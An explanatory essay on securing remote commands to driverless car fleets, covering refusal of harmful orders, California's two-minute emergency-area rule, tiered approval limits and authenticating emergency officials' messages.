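A machine could be built to refuse certain orders, whoever sends them. A car could refuse to unlock its doors while moving, or respond to a stop order on a level crossing by stopping just beyond it. These limits would still protect the car if an intruder controlled every server. In 2018, Paez reported that California required makers of driverless cars to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for detecting and responding to "false vehicle control commands". If a false command carries valid credentials, the car can recognise it only from its content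 or circumstances.

But some orders are harmful only in large numbers. One car can reasonably pull over on a wide street, but 100 cars pulling over on the same street can block it. The system therefore needs to limit the number of orders as well as let machines refuse harmful ones.

### California's two-minute rule

All these limits can hinder an emergency response. At ten orders a minute, a supervisor would need 83 minutes to reach the 829 cars in the San Francisco power cut and five hours to reach a fleet of 3,000. Emergency services cannot wait that long for a company to move its cars away from a fire or a shooting.

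A California law published by FindLaw, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The official must set an initial duration, and officials can extend it if necessary. Companies must also answer a telephone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds, and their remote staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle or have it move as an official directs. An operator in California therefore cannot protect its fleet by removing the remote stop command.

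The two-minute deadline applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the area. In an announcement, the California DMV went further, saying that vehicles already inside must leave and that violations can lead to restrictions on a company's permit. But in its reasons for the final text, the DMV said it had changed a definition after commenters said the draft went beyond the law. The final definition requires a company only to "issue direction to its fleet".

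In traffic like that of 4 July, a company could send its cars an instruction to leave within seconds, but they would remain stuck. If the mobile network were also down, some cars would not receive the instruction. A car could check for closed areas whenever it reconnects and before it enters a district with known gaps in coverage.

A second employee, if one is always on duty, can approve an order within two minutes, but a staged release takes longer. An operator can reconcile speed with security by applying different limits to different orders. The table gives one possible scheme.

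| Order | Harm if the order is false | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a few blocks for an hour | Detours and missed rides | One approval, a maximum area and an automatic expiry |
| Pull over at the next safe place | Stranded passengers and blocked streets | One approval for a few cars, two for more |
| Stop immediately | Collisions and blocked ambulances | One car at a time without a second approval |
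| Unlock the doors | Theft or danger to passengers | One car at a time, and never while it is moving |
| Install new software | Potentially anything the machine can do | Two signatures and several stages over days |

An order to avoid an area can take effect quickly because it is temporary and each car still chooses its own safe route. The order needs a maximum area because an intruder who could close the whole city would leave the cars with nowhere to go. Any closure above that limit should require a second approval, which the company can still obtain within two minutes.

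The official's message needs protection too. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new regulations, permits "commonly available communication methods" and lets the official identify the area with just a street address or junction. A police officer who has only a telephone can therefore use the system easily. However, the definition does not mention authentication, so a convincing impostor might be able to clear robotaxis from a neighbourhood.

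Companies have a chance to prevent this when an official gives notice of wanting to use the system. The company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, and it could issue credentials or agree on a call-back number at the same time. If an unknown official sends an unexpected message, the company could send the instruction immediately with a short expiry time and verify the sender before extending it.
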